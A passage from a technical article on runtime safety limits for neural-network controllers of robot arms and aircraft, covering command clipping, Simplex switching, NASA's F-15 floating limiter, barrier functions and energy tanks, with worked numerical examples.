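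UniLabSim puts the rate limit after the range check. If the order were reversed and the network commanded 100 N·m for long enough, the rate limiter's internal value would climb to 100 N·m while the range check held the output at 35 N·m. When the network then commanded zero, the internal value would take 0.26 seconds to fall to 35 N·m, and the arm would keep pressing at full torque until it did. With the range check first, the torque starts to fall at once and reaches zero in 0.14 seconds. That is still slow for a trapped hand, so the designer may want to let torque fall faster than it rises, and a stop should bypass the rate limit.

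SafeContract, Gupta's monitoring toolkit, clips each joint's command to a range, limits its change from the previous command (the "velocity"), and then clips it to the range again. Gupta explains that the second clip is necessary because the velocity limit can push a command back out of range. This can happen only if the previous command was out of range, which can occur at start-up or when somebody has just narrowed the range. Otherwise, the limited command lies between two values that are both in range.

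For example, take a position range of −0.25 to 0.25 radians and a velocity limit of 0.05 radians per command. Somebody switches the arm on with the joint at 0.40 radians, the monitor treats that as the previous command, and the network asks for 0.60:

1. The first clip reduces 0.60 to 0.25.
2. The velocity limit allows a move of only 0.05 from 0.40, which gives 0.35.
3. The second clip reduces 0.35 to 0.25.

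The final target is in range, but it has moved 0.15 radians in one step, three times the velocity limit. With a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian, the low-level loop would suddenly command 30 N·m. Without the second clip, the target would return gradually through 0.35 and 0.30, but would be out of range for both steps. No order of checks can satisfy both limits here, so the designer must choose which limit to relax. A torque range that protects a hand should take priority over smoothness. For a position target, a gradual return is usually safer, or the monitor can prevent startup until somebody moves the joint into range.

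The timeout needs its own timer because a crashed program cannot report that it has crashed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (2017) describes two cases. Software that runs slightly late can delay other programs, which then act on old sensor readings. Software that runs very late produces no output for the monitor to check, while inertia carries the machine towards an unsafe state. At 1.4 m/s, the arm travels 8.4 cm during a 60-millisecond timeout.

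A timeout that only checks whether commands keep arriving can miss a crash if the policy issues its targets in batches. If the policy crashes after filling a buffer with one second of targets, the buffer keeps supplying commands until it is empty. A better timeout measures the age of the sensor readings used to compute each command. DAM (Detachable Action Monitor, 2026), an open-source monitor, specifies a maximum age for observations and a deadline for each control cycle.

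### Clipping and scaling

When a command covers several joints, there are two common ways to bring it within limits. Suppose the network commands 30 N·m at one joint and 5 N·m at another, and each joint has a limit of 10 N·m. Clipping treats each joint separately and gives (10, 5). Scaling multiplies both torques by the same factor:

s = min(1, 10/|u₁|, 10/|u₂|)

Here s is one third, so the scaled command is (10, 1.7). Plotted with one axis per joint, the original command points 9° away from the first axis. Scaling keeps that angle, while clipping increases it to 27°.

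Clipping also changes the direction of the force at the tool, while scaling preserves it. Take an arm that moves in a horizontal plane, with two half-metre links at right angles. At rest, the original torques make the tool push with 51 N at 11° from the line of the second link. Clipping and scaling both keep the torques within their limits, but clipping gives a push of 14 N at 45°, and scaling gives 17 N at 11°. The clipped push therefore points much further sideways than the network commanded, perhaps towards somebody standing beside the path.

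Scaling makes each joint's torque depend on the command to the other. If a fault changes the first torque from 30 to 3,000 N·m, scaling reduces the second from 5 to less than 0.02 N·m, which practically disables that joint. Clipping would leave the second torque unchanged. Even without a fault, scaling reduces the second torque to 1.7 N·m, so the arm can drop if the joint needs 5 N·m to hold up the forearm. The monitor should therefore reject implausible values before scaling, and scale only the torque that remains after compensating for gravity.

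### Holding the last command or rejecting the new one

If the limit is 35 N·m, clipping a command of 36 N·m to 35 probably preserves its intended effect. But a command of 3,000 N·m suggests that something has broken, and the clipped value is then no more trustworthy than the original, so a monitor can reject the command instead. In DAM, a rejection by any check outranks clipping, and clipping outranks passing. DAM also treats a check that crashes or runs out of time as a rejection, so these failures cannot let a command through. It has a mode that records violations without acting on them, which is useful during commissioning but dangerous if left on afterwards.

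A monitor that rejects a command still has to send the drive something. The obvious choices are the last accepted command and zero, and their effects depend on what the command controls:

| Command | Holding the last value | Sending zero |
|---|---|---|
| Position target | The arm goes to the target and stops, or presses on whatever blocks it | The arm moves to its zero position |
| Speed | The arm keeps moving | The arm brakes and holds still |
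| Torque | The arm keeps accelerating or pressing | The arm falls if nothing compensates for its weight |
| Coil voltage | The current can keep rising | The current decays |
| Stimulation amplitude | Treatment continues at the last level | Symptoms may return |

Holding a torque command constant is rarely safe. Ignoring gravity, a constant 10 N·m at the elbow speeds up a tool half a metre away by 0.3 m/s in 60 milliseconds, which alone exceeds the 0.26 m/s limit for striking a trapped hand. Holding a position target is better, but if a hand is blocking the joint, the joint keeps pressing on it. Resetting the target to the joint's measured angle removes the spring force.

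Rejection can also leave the machine stuck. If the arm does not move, the network's input barely changes, and the network may repeat the command that the monitor just rejected. DAM therefore defines a chain of fallbacks. The robot first holds its position, returns to its home position if that fails, and makes an emergency stop if returning home fails too. Returning home is risky for the 4 kg arm, because it could drag a trapped hand along. The arm should skip that step after a contact.

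Stopping, the last step in the chain, is unsuitable for some robots, such as a humanoid that would fall over. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alternatives, including a controlled retreat, setting the load down and handing control to a person. The paper also recommends limiting the number of automatic recovery attempts, since each attempt can add contact, wear or delay.

### What a monitor can watch

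TR 5469, a technical report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes three arrangements that can keep a machine safe when its AI component fails, and designers can combine them. A conventional back-up can take over, either as another controller or by switching off the power. A supervisor can restrict the AI to a safe set of commands. Several AI components can also vote. If three networks command 8, 9 and 60 N·m at the elbow, the median is 9 N·m, whereas the average is about 26 N·m. Voting helps little if all three networks learned the same mistake, so the range limit still has to be applied after the vote.

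A monitor can examine the network's inputs, outputs or internal activity to decide when to switch to a back-up. An input monitor looks for situations unlike the training data. Simple bounds on each input are unlikely to find them, because every joint angle can be ordinary while the combination is new. A monitor of internal activity might use the network's confidence estimate, but according to the report, networks are often confidently wrong. Output checks avoid both problems, because a torque of 100 N·m is too much whether it came from a strange image, a damaged weight or a bad training run. However, they act only after the network has made its mistake.

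The report allows the monitor to use machine learning, for instance a smaller network trained on the main network's outputs, but the developers must then justify how independent the monitor is from the main network. For machines with inertia or instability, the report also requires the monitor to act while the back-up can still reach a safe state without breaking a limit on the way. This last requirement is the basis of the Simplex architecture.

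### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback. A decision module watches the machine and switches to the fallback when necessary. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) classes Simplex as one kind of run-time assurance, in which a monitor acts when it detects a violation during operation. In aviation, ASTM (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative or supplement to proving a complex function safe in advance. The monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function.

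Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the switching rule precisely. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. It contains no unsafe state, and if the machine is in R and the fallback is in charge, the next state is in R too. With s for the current state, a for the network's command and f(s, a) for the state one time step later, the module has to switch whenever

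f(s, a) is outside R

The test depends on the command's result, not its size, because it may be possible to recover from a large torque far from anybody but not from a small one close to a hand.

The region R is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues emphasise this distinction. An arm moving down at 1.4 m/s, 5 cm above a hand on a table, has not touched anybody. Its 35 N·m motor needs 13 cm to stop it, however. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², it will strike the hand at

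√(1.4² − 2 × 7.5 × 0.05) = 1.1 m/s

which is more than four times the limit for a trapped hand.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe how an automatic system took over in time to save an F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot had lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was the pilot, but the system would work the same way with a neural network, because it needs only the aircraft's path and what the recovery manoeuvre can achieve.

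### Switching while the arm can still stop

It might seem enough to switch when the arm is 13 cm above the hand. But the monitor checks at intervals, and in the worst case the network commands full torque downwards immediately after a check. For a monitor that checks every 20 milliseconds, the calculation is:

- The motor's 35 N·m and gravity's 20 N·m together accelerate the arm at 27.5 m/s².
- In 20 milliseconds the arm travels 3.4 cm and speeds up from 1.4 to 1.95 m/s.
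- Stopping from 1.95 m/s takes another 25 cm.

The monitor therefore has to switch at 29 cm, more than twice the simple braking distance. If it checked every millisecond, it could switch at 14 cm, so it is worth running the monitor faster than the network. If a separate safety function keeps the arm from exceeding 1.4 m/s, the 20-millisecond monitor can also switch later, at 16 cm.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to turn such a calculation into a trigger. The most cautious shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the machine could move in one step, and switches whenever the machine leaves the smaller region. For the arm, this means switching at 29 cm whatever the network commands. The second simulates the actual command for one step. At 20 cm, a command that keeps the speed constant leaves the arm 17 cm from the hand, and the arm needs 13 cm to stop, so the monitor can allow the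 command. If the machine's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor can instead compute every state the machine might reach in one step and switch if any lies outside the recoverable region. The less cautious methods leave the network in control for longer but depend more on the model's accuracy.

Recent work expresses the trigger as a deadline. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) assigns each state the time for which a safety certificate remains valid. If Φ(x) is the time remaining in state x and Δt is the interval between checks, the fallback takes over as soon as

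Φ(x) ≤ Δt

For the descending arm, the worst-case time remaining is 31 milliseconds at 40 cm and 20 milliseconds at 29 cm. A monitor with a 20-millisecond interval therefore has to act at 29 cm. Expressing the margin as a time lets designers compare it directly with computing and communication delays.

The guarantee requires engineers to verify in advance that the fallback can safely take over from every state in which the deadline might trigger it, and it assumes that the switch is instantaneous. A real switch might take 5 milliseconds, in which case the arm would have to start switching with 25 milliseconds remaining, at a height of 33 cm.

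It is sometimes better to switch to the recovery controller before the last safe moment. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) chooses the switching time based on how recoverable the current state is, how much the recovery controller would help compared with carrying on, and how abrupt the handover would be. It considers only times when certified recovery is still possible. For the arm, switching earlier would allow gentler braking but would interrupt the network more often.

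*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) tries to avoid abrupt handovers by blending the two controllers' outputs:

u = W₁ × u_network + W₂ × u_fallback

In the classic Simplex architecture the weights jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whereas here they can take values in between. This makes the transition smoother, but a blend of two safe commands is not necessarily safe. If the network steers the arm to the left of somebody's hand and the fallback steers it to the right, an equal blend steers it straight at the hand. Blending also reduces the fallback's braking force during the transition. A designer who uses it has to check the blended command itself against the recoverable region.

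### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback controller stays in control permanently once it has taken over. That suits an arm that has hit somebody, since a person should inspect it before it moves again. But if the arm has only come too close to the table, a permanent switch would end its work unnecessarily.

Returning control at the same boundary that triggered the switch would make the arm alternate rapidly between controllers. Phan and colleagues offer two remedies. The monitor can simulate the network's behaviour for several steps and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch. A simpler method is to wait until the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. The arm that handed over at 29 cm might wait until it was 40 cm from the hand. (The paper's formula for this method uses the largest distance to any state that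 would trigger a switch. The margin described in its text is the smallest.)

The rule for returning control to the learned controller affects performance more than safety. If it returns control too early, the original switching rule switches back to the fallback, as long as the state at the moment of return is recoverable. While the fallback is active, the Neural Simplex Architecture keeps the learned controller running in the background and retrains it to propose fewer unrecoverable commands.

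The fallback controller can be hard to design because it must work from every state in which it might take over, including states that only a network issuing bad commands would produce. Braking is enough for the 4 kg arm, but a walking robot needs a fallback that can keep the robot balanced from an awkward posture, and verifying that fallback may be nearly as hard as verifying the network.

### NASA's limiter for neural-network commands

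NASA had to make many of these choices when it tested adaptive flight controls on a modified F-15. In 2006 the aircraft flew with a neural network that kept learning during the flight and adjusted the controls after a simulated failure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the network's commands needed limits because the software was experimental and ran on a single computer, with no duplicate to check it. The limits had to allow large corrections after a serious failure but also protect the aircraft from a hardover, a fault in which the network suddenly outputs an extreme command and holds it.

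The limits ran in the aircraft's flight control computers, which had four redundant channels, not in the network's own computer. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the first design, which compared the aircraft's acceleration, speed, angles and other measurements with fixed limits and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls when any of them went out of range. When the engineers inserted a nose-up hardover to test it, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped because the lateral acceleration stayed just within its limit. The team judged both responses unacceptable. The pilots had asked that a disengagement change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g laterally.

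The first monitor failed because it acted only after the aircraft had responded. Its replacement, the floating limiter, limited the network's commands directly. It placed a window around the current command, within which the command could change at any rate. The window slowly re-centred on the command. If the command moved quickly in one direction, it reached the edge of the window and could then advance only at the window's speed. At that point the limiter stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for too long, the aircraft returned to conventional control. A command beyond a fixed outer range caused an immediate return. With this limiter, the same nose-up hardover produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

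On the 4 kg arm, a floating limiter could use a window that extends 5 N·m either side of the current torque and moves at 10 N·m per second, and could disengage the network after 0.1 seconds at the edge. If the network's command jumped from zero to 35 N·m, the torque would reach 5 N·m at once and 6 N·m by the time the limiter disengaged the network. Half a metre from the joint, 6 N·m produces a push of 12 N, compared with 70 N if the monitor only clipped at 35 N·m. The network could still reach 35 N·m by increasing its command over about three seconds, so the fixed range remains necessary.

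NASA's engineers gave the limiter three sets of values, because it had to be tight when the network first engaged, looser while the network responded to a failure, and different again once the aircraft had settled. A command could stay at the limit for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, before disengagement. To test the settings, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserted a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one simulated case, the limiter reduced the peak from 11 g to 2.5 g. Loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80 per cent of the design limit, compared with more than 200 per cent without the limiter.

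The limiter also disengaged the network unnecessarily. In a few simulations with large failures, it did so almost as soon as the network engaged. Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the only safety disengagements during the flights followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The flights therefore showed that the limiter could allow most normal flying without disengaging the network. The evidence that it could contain a hardover came from deliberately inserted faults.

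NASA wanted to limit structural load, and the project tried to monitor it on board. Bomben and colleagues found that the model for calculating the load needed more memory than the flight control processor had, and later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway. The team instead restricted flights to manoeuvres in which the worst predicted load was within 70 per cent of the design limit.

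Commands kept within limits could still make the aircraft harder to fly. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the network generally improved the pitch response after a simulated tail failure. But it introduced a tendency in roll toward pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. A floating window gives little protection against this because it lets small, rapid commands through at full speed.

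### Limits and task failure in three robot policies

Gupta tested SafeContract in simulation with three pretrained policies, measuring how much limits interfere with a robot's task and how well violations of those limits predict that the task will fail. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT each pushed a T-shaped block onto a target, and ACT transferred a cube using a pair of arms with 14 joints in all. Each policy ran with and without SafeContract, for a total of 450 episodes per condition.

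| Policy | Episodes per condition | Success without limits | Success with limits | Velocity violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 200 | 58% | 57% | 772 |
| VQ-BeT | 200 | 56.5% | 54.5% | 1,847 |
| ACT | 50 | 62% | 56% | 4,758 |

The tests were too small to establish Gupta's claim of enforcement without degradation, although they found no statistically significant loss for any of the policies. For ACT, success fell from 31 episodes in 50 to 28 in 50, and the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 25 percentage points to a gain of 13. Detecting a real loss of 6 points with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,050 episodes per condition. Success also fell slightly for the other two policies. Over all 450 episodes, it fell from 57.8 to 55.8 per cent, which is compatible with no effect or with a loss of about 8 points.

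How much a monitor interferes with the task also depends on where its limits are set. SafeContract can set its velocity limits from demonstrations, so that 99 per cent of the recorded changes stay within them. These limits interfere little because they follow what the robot normally does, but they are not derived from injury data. A limit of 0.26 m/s for a trapped hand might be far below the speed in the demonstrations, and would then slow the task much more.

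Gupta measured how well a quantity predicted failure using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher value of that quantity than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The calculations used 100 episodes each for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, and 50 for ACT.

| Measure | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
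| Velocity violations | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Direction reversals | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Velocity violations barely predicted failure. For Diffusion Policy, episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements in successful episodes. Failed episodes had more reversals (changes in a command's sign) because the policy moved back and forth instead of making progress. Jerk helped predict failure mainly for VQ-BeT, which builds its actions from a fixed set of discrete codes and tends to jump between them.

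Velocity limits are still useful despite these results, because they limit how hard the arm can hit someone, whether or not violations predict task success. An arm can break somebody's hand while completing its task at 3 m/s, or fail by stalling without hurting anyone. For a monitor that hands over to a fallback when the network seems to be failing, Gupta's finding suggests that velocity violations would be a poor trigger and that reversals look more promising. But Gupta calculated each measure over a whole episode, so it is unclear whether reversals would give warning early enough for a fallback to act.

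Gupta notes that SafeContract does not guarantee safety, that real robots may behave differently, and that the tests covered only three of eleven known types of policy. A monitor that checks only commands also cannot detect some mistakes. For example, the 4 kg arm could smoothly and slowly pick up a knife instead of a spoon and hold it out to somebody blade first, with every command within the torque and speed limits.

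## Limits that change with speed and stored energy

A fixed limit on a command has to be strict enough for the most dangerous moment, so it is stricter than necessary the rest of the time. Clause 10.2.3 of the technical report TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can restrict a learned component so heavily that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself", which removes the benefit of using the component.

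The 4 kg arm has this problem with the 7.8 N cap that would keep it below 1.4 m/s over half a metre of travel. A network trained to move quickly will command more than 7.8 N most of the time, first to accelerate and then to brake, so two quite different networks would move the arm in much the same way. The cap also limits braking force, so stopping from 1.4 m/s takes 50 cm, compared with less than 6 cm at the 70 N that a 35 N·m elbow motor can exert half a metre from the joint. A horizontal move of half a metre from rest to rest would take at least 1.0 second under the cap. If the arm could use the full 70 N and only had to stop accelerating at 1.4 m/s, the same move would take 0.44 seconds.

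The permitted command should therefore depend on the machine's state, including the arm's speed. A push of 20 N is harmless when the arm is at rest and nobody is in the way, but not when the arm is moving at 1.4 m/s. TR 5469 explains that limits based only on the controller's present input are usually unsuitable for such systems, because the danger depends on the state, which does not respond instantly to a new command. It recommends control-theory methods such as barrier functions.

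### A barrier function for kinetic energy

A barrier function is non-negative in a system's safe region and helps prove that the system will never leave that region. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) compares barrier functions to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will settle at its target.

For the arm's kinetic energy, a suitable barrier function is

h = E_max − ½mv²

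With E_max at 3.92 J, the energy of 4 kg moving at 1.4 m/s, h reaches zero at the speed limit for striking a free hand. The arm must slow its approach to that limit, so the designer requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how quickly the arm may use up its remaining margin. If h starts positive, it can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Kinetic energy changes at the rate F × v, where F is the net force in the direction of motion. Therefore dh/dt = −F × v, and the condition becomes

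F × v ≤ αh

At 1.0 m/s the arm has 2.0 J of kinetic energy, which leaves h at 1.92 J. With α at 5 per second, the net force may add at most 9.6 W, so it may be at most 9.6 N. At other speeds the limits are:

| Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | h (J) | Highest net force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.42 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 9.6 |
| 1.3 | 3.38 | 0.54 | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
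| 1.5 | 4.50 | −0.58 | −1.9 |

Braking removes energy, so the condition always allows it below the limit. If somebody shoves the arm to 1.5 m/s, the condition requires a braking force of at least 1.9 N. That is gentle, and the excess energy takes 0.2 seconds to fall by 63 per cent. TR 5469 suggests also using a barrier function to trigger a conventional stabilising controller. Here, that controller could brake the arm at full torque whenever h is negative.

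The net force includes gravity. If the arm is moving straight down at 1.0 m/s, its 39 N weight exceeds the 9.6 N limit, so the motor has to hold it back with about 30 N.

A larger α allows more force near the limit, but it requires faster updates. At 1.0 m/s, an α of 50 would allow 96 N. If the drive held that force for 20 milliseconds, the arm would reach 1.48 m/s before the next check. With α at 5, it would reach only 1.05 m/s.

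A barrier function can also depend on position. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) uses one with a speed term that slows the machine as it approaches the edge of its permitted region. A machine with low inertia may approach faster because it is easier to slow down. For the descending arm, a simple function of this kind is

h = F_b × d − ½mv²

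where d is the height above the table and F_b is the net braking force, about 30 N after subtracting the arm's weight from the motor's 70 N. At 13 cm the arm may move at 1.4 m/s, which agrees with its braking distance. At 5 cm it may move at only 0.87 m/s, whereas a 2 kg arm with the same net braking force could still move at 1.2 m/s.

### The smallest change that makes a command safe

The general method looks for the safe command closest to the one the network proposed:

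minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here x is the state, f(x) is how the state would change with no command, and G(x) gives the effect of the command u. The gradient ∇h converts changes in the state into changes in h. The same calculation can include torque limits. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) uses this form to filter joint torques. The filter does not change a command that already meets every condition, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

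Suppose two joints turn at 2 and 1 radians per second, and the network commands torques of 10 and −5 N·m. The negative torque brakes the second joint. Together the torques add 2 × 10 − 1 × 5 = 15 W. If the barrier condition allows only 10 W, the filter outputs the closest permitted command, 8 and −6 N·m, which increases the braking torque from 5 to 6 N·m. Scaling both torques by two-thirds would also give 10 W, but it would reduce the braking torque to 3.3 N·m.

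Sometimes no command meets every condition. Suppose the arm is moving horizontally at 1.3 m/s while its elbow motor applies 10 N·m, and a rate limit allows a change of only 5 N·m per command. The next torque must be at least 5 N·m, which produces a force of 10 N at half a metre, but the barrier condition allows only 2.1 N. The programmer must decide in advance what the filter will do in this case, because a solver that finds no answer may return an error or an unusable number. The filter could override the rate limit and brake the arm. It is also common to let the solver violate the barrier condition at a high penalty, but the guarantee doesn't hold during the violation.

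Zanella and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the optimisation has a solution and the resulting control law suits the robot's actual dynamics. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem describe a barrier filter by Autenrieb that kept a simulated missile within limits on its angle of attack, load and control surfaces. The filter's guarantee also depends on assumptions about modelling and tuning.

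Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, apply the smallest-change method to a learned policy that moves a simulated arm across a table. They calculate a function V that is 0 at the goal and 1 at obstacles, and require the tool's velocity u to satisfy

∇V · u ≤ −kV

If the network's velocity does not satisfy this condition, the filter substitutes the closest one that does. The condition is stricter than obstacle avoidance requires because V must keep falling until the tool reaches the goal, so the filter can reject a safe pause or detour. It can also require too high a speed. For example, if k is 1 per second, V is 0.8 and V changes by only 0.5 per metre, the tool must move at 1.6 m/s or faster. The filter therefore needs a separate speed limit near people, which may conflict with the condition on V. Fawn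 and Scheutz also leave out cases in which the arm is already touching an obstacle, such as when it has trapped somebody's hand.

### Limiting only the motion towards a person

A limit on total kinetic energy also slows movements away from a person or past them. Zanella and colleagues instead limit

K = ½ × m_d × max(v_d, 0)²

where v_d is the tool's speed towards an expected contact and m_d is the effective mass in that direction. When the tool retreats, v_d is negative and K is zero, so the filter does not restrict it.

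Suppose the arm's effective mass is 4 kg in every direction, and its tool moves at 2.0 m/s at 60 degrees to the line towards somebody's hand. The tool approaches the hand at 1.0 m/s, so K is 2 J, within the 3.92 J limit. The total kinetic energy is 8 J, so applying the same limit to the total would slow the tool to 1.4 m/s. In experiments on a robot arm with more joints than its task required, the directional filter allowed about four times the peak tool speed of a total-energy filter with the same energy limit.

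The extra speed depends on knowing where the person is. If the hand in the example is actually straight ahead, the tool reaches it with 8 J, twice the intended limit. Somebody behind the arm has no protection unless the designer also adds a condition for that direction. A designer with unreliable cameras may therefore do better to limit total energy, even though the arm will move more slowly.

### Passivity and energy tanks

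Energy tanks approach the problem by budgeting the energy that a controller puts into the robot. Their original purpose is to make the robot passive. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) defines a passive system as one with a storage function, often its energy, that grows no faster than its inputs supply power. For a robot touching its surroundings, this means

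stored energy now ≤ stored energy at the start + work done on the robot from outside

The stored energy includes whatever remains in the controller's budget.

Passivity prevents a common kind of instability. A stiff controller with a short delay can make a tool bounce harder and harder against a table, because it adds a little energy with each bounce. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, explain that a passive robot cannot build up unlimited energy this way against any passive object. If the robot is not passive, at least one passive object would make it unstable. This is a strong reason to make a robot passive if it will touch things its designers never modelled.

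The tank is a number in software, measured in joules. At each control step, the software calculates how much energy the command will use, subtracts it from the tank and scales the command down if too little remains. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, calculate the scaling factor as

γ = min(1, P_max/p, E/(p × Δt))

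where p is the absolute value of the requested power, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left and Δt is the length of the step. The tank then loses γ × p × Δt.

Suppose the network asks the arm to push with 25 N while moving at 1 m/s, which requires 25 W. The limit is 10 W, so the power rule scales the command by 0.4. With 0.05 J left and a 10-millisecond step, the request would use 0.25 J, so the energy rule scales it by 0.2. If the request stays at 25 W and the tank starts with 0.25 J, it empties in three steps:

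| Step | Energy before (J) | Factor from power limit | Factor from tank | Factor applied | Energy after (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the rule uses absolute power, it limits braking as well as pushing. If the arm is moving at 1.4 m/s and the network commands 70 N of braking, the requested power is 98 W, and the rule cuts the force to about 7 N. The permitted force rises as the arm slows, but the arm travels 37 cm before stopping, compared with less than 6 cm under the full 70 N. Braking also drains energy from the tank, and an empty tank allows no braking. A better rule counts only power that adds energy to the arm. Zanella and colleagues calculate the energy used in a step by multiplying each joint's torque by the angle it turns and adding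 the results. They subtract the total from the tank only when it is positive. This calculation is exact if the torque stays constant during the step.

The method still commands zero torque when the energy tank is empty, so the arm may coast or fall. An empty tank should therefore trigger a controlled stop whose braking does not depend on the energy left in the tank.

Many energy tanks refill. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) describes one that gains the energy lost in damping and stays between a lower and an upper bound. Without the upper bound, a long period of gentle movement could build up a large reserve, which the network could release in a single blow.

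The starting budget matters just as much. A tank with 100 J makes the robot formally passive but holds enough energy to accelerate the 4 kg arm to 7 m/s. Zanella and colleagues warn that such a budget has no connection to safety. They propose running the learned policy many times without the tank, recording the most energy it uses, and setting the budget slightly higher. In their simulation of a robot opening a door, an outside force made the policy use far more energy than normal until the tank ran out and stopped it, so an empty tank can also be a sign that a task is going wrong.

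An energy budget based on normal use can still be too large to keep a person safe. If a task uses 5 J over ten seconds, a faulty network could release all of it at once and bring the arm to 1.6 m/s. A 10 W limit would slow the acceleration, but the arm could still pass 1.4 m/s after 0.4 seconds. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) argues that tanks should measure energy and power, and not be "blindly used to recover passivity". It describes the balance between passivity, safety and performance as an open problem.

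The same kind of running total can limit the charge from a stimulating electrode. If the limit is 1.8 microcoulombs per phase and 1.6 have already been delivered, 0.2 remain. A command for 4 mA over the next 0.1 milliseconds would deliver 0.4 microcoulombs, so the software would halve the current. Charge accumulates whenever current flows, so this limit works even when nothing moves, unlike a limit on the energy an arm delivers.

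### Taking small objects from a person's hand

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a network to guide a UR3e robot arm as it picks small objects from a person's palm. During training in simulation, the network received a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for forces above 50 N. Without this part of the reward, 52 per cent of simulated runs exceeded 50 N. The final policy succeeded in about 87 per cent of 1,000 runs and had a reported violation rate of 0.2 per cent. (The paper also gives the number of violations as one, which would be 0.1 per cent of 1,000 runs.)

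For the real robot, the team added a filter based on kinetic energy. It assumes an effective mass of 0.93 kg and a limit of 0.30 J, which corresponds to a speed of

√(2 × 0.30/0.93) = 0.80 m/s

The paper derives a barrier condition of the kind described above. The published algorithm, however, only smooths the commanded velocity and scales it down if it exceeds a fixed cap of 0.80 m/s. It reads the tool's actual speed but does not use that reading to choose the command.

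Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy limit keeps the contact force below 50 N, but the limit alone does not ensure this. In the collision model used earlier, with a hand stiffness of 75 N/mm, 0.93 kg moving at 0.80 m/s produces a peak force of 133 N on a free hand and 212 N on a trapped one. To keep the force on a trapped hand to 50 N with the 0.30 J limit, the stiffness would have to be below about 4 N/mm. With the standard's stiffness, the speed cap would have to be 0.19 m/s. The mass also looks low. The gripper alone weighs about 0.9 kg, so 0.93 kg appears to leave out most of the arm. With an effective mass of 3 kg, the kinetic energy at 0.80 m/s would be 0.97 J, more than three times the limit.

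In 360 handovers on the real robot, with twelve people and five objects, the measured force nevertheless stayed below 10 N every time and below 7 N in 95 per cent of cases. This is evidence that the whole system was gentle in these conditions. It is only weak evidence of the filter's effect, because no real trials were run without it for comparison, and a policy that approaches slowly may never reach the cap. The participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot.

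Accuracy was lower with the gentler motion, which may have caused the loss. In 30 separate reaching trials, only half ended within 1 cm of the target. Mulkana and colleagues partly blame the filter for suppressing small corrections near the target. But a cap of 0.80 m/s would not affect slow corrections, so the smoothing or the difference between simulation and reality seems a more likely cause.

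### Feeling a way through a maze

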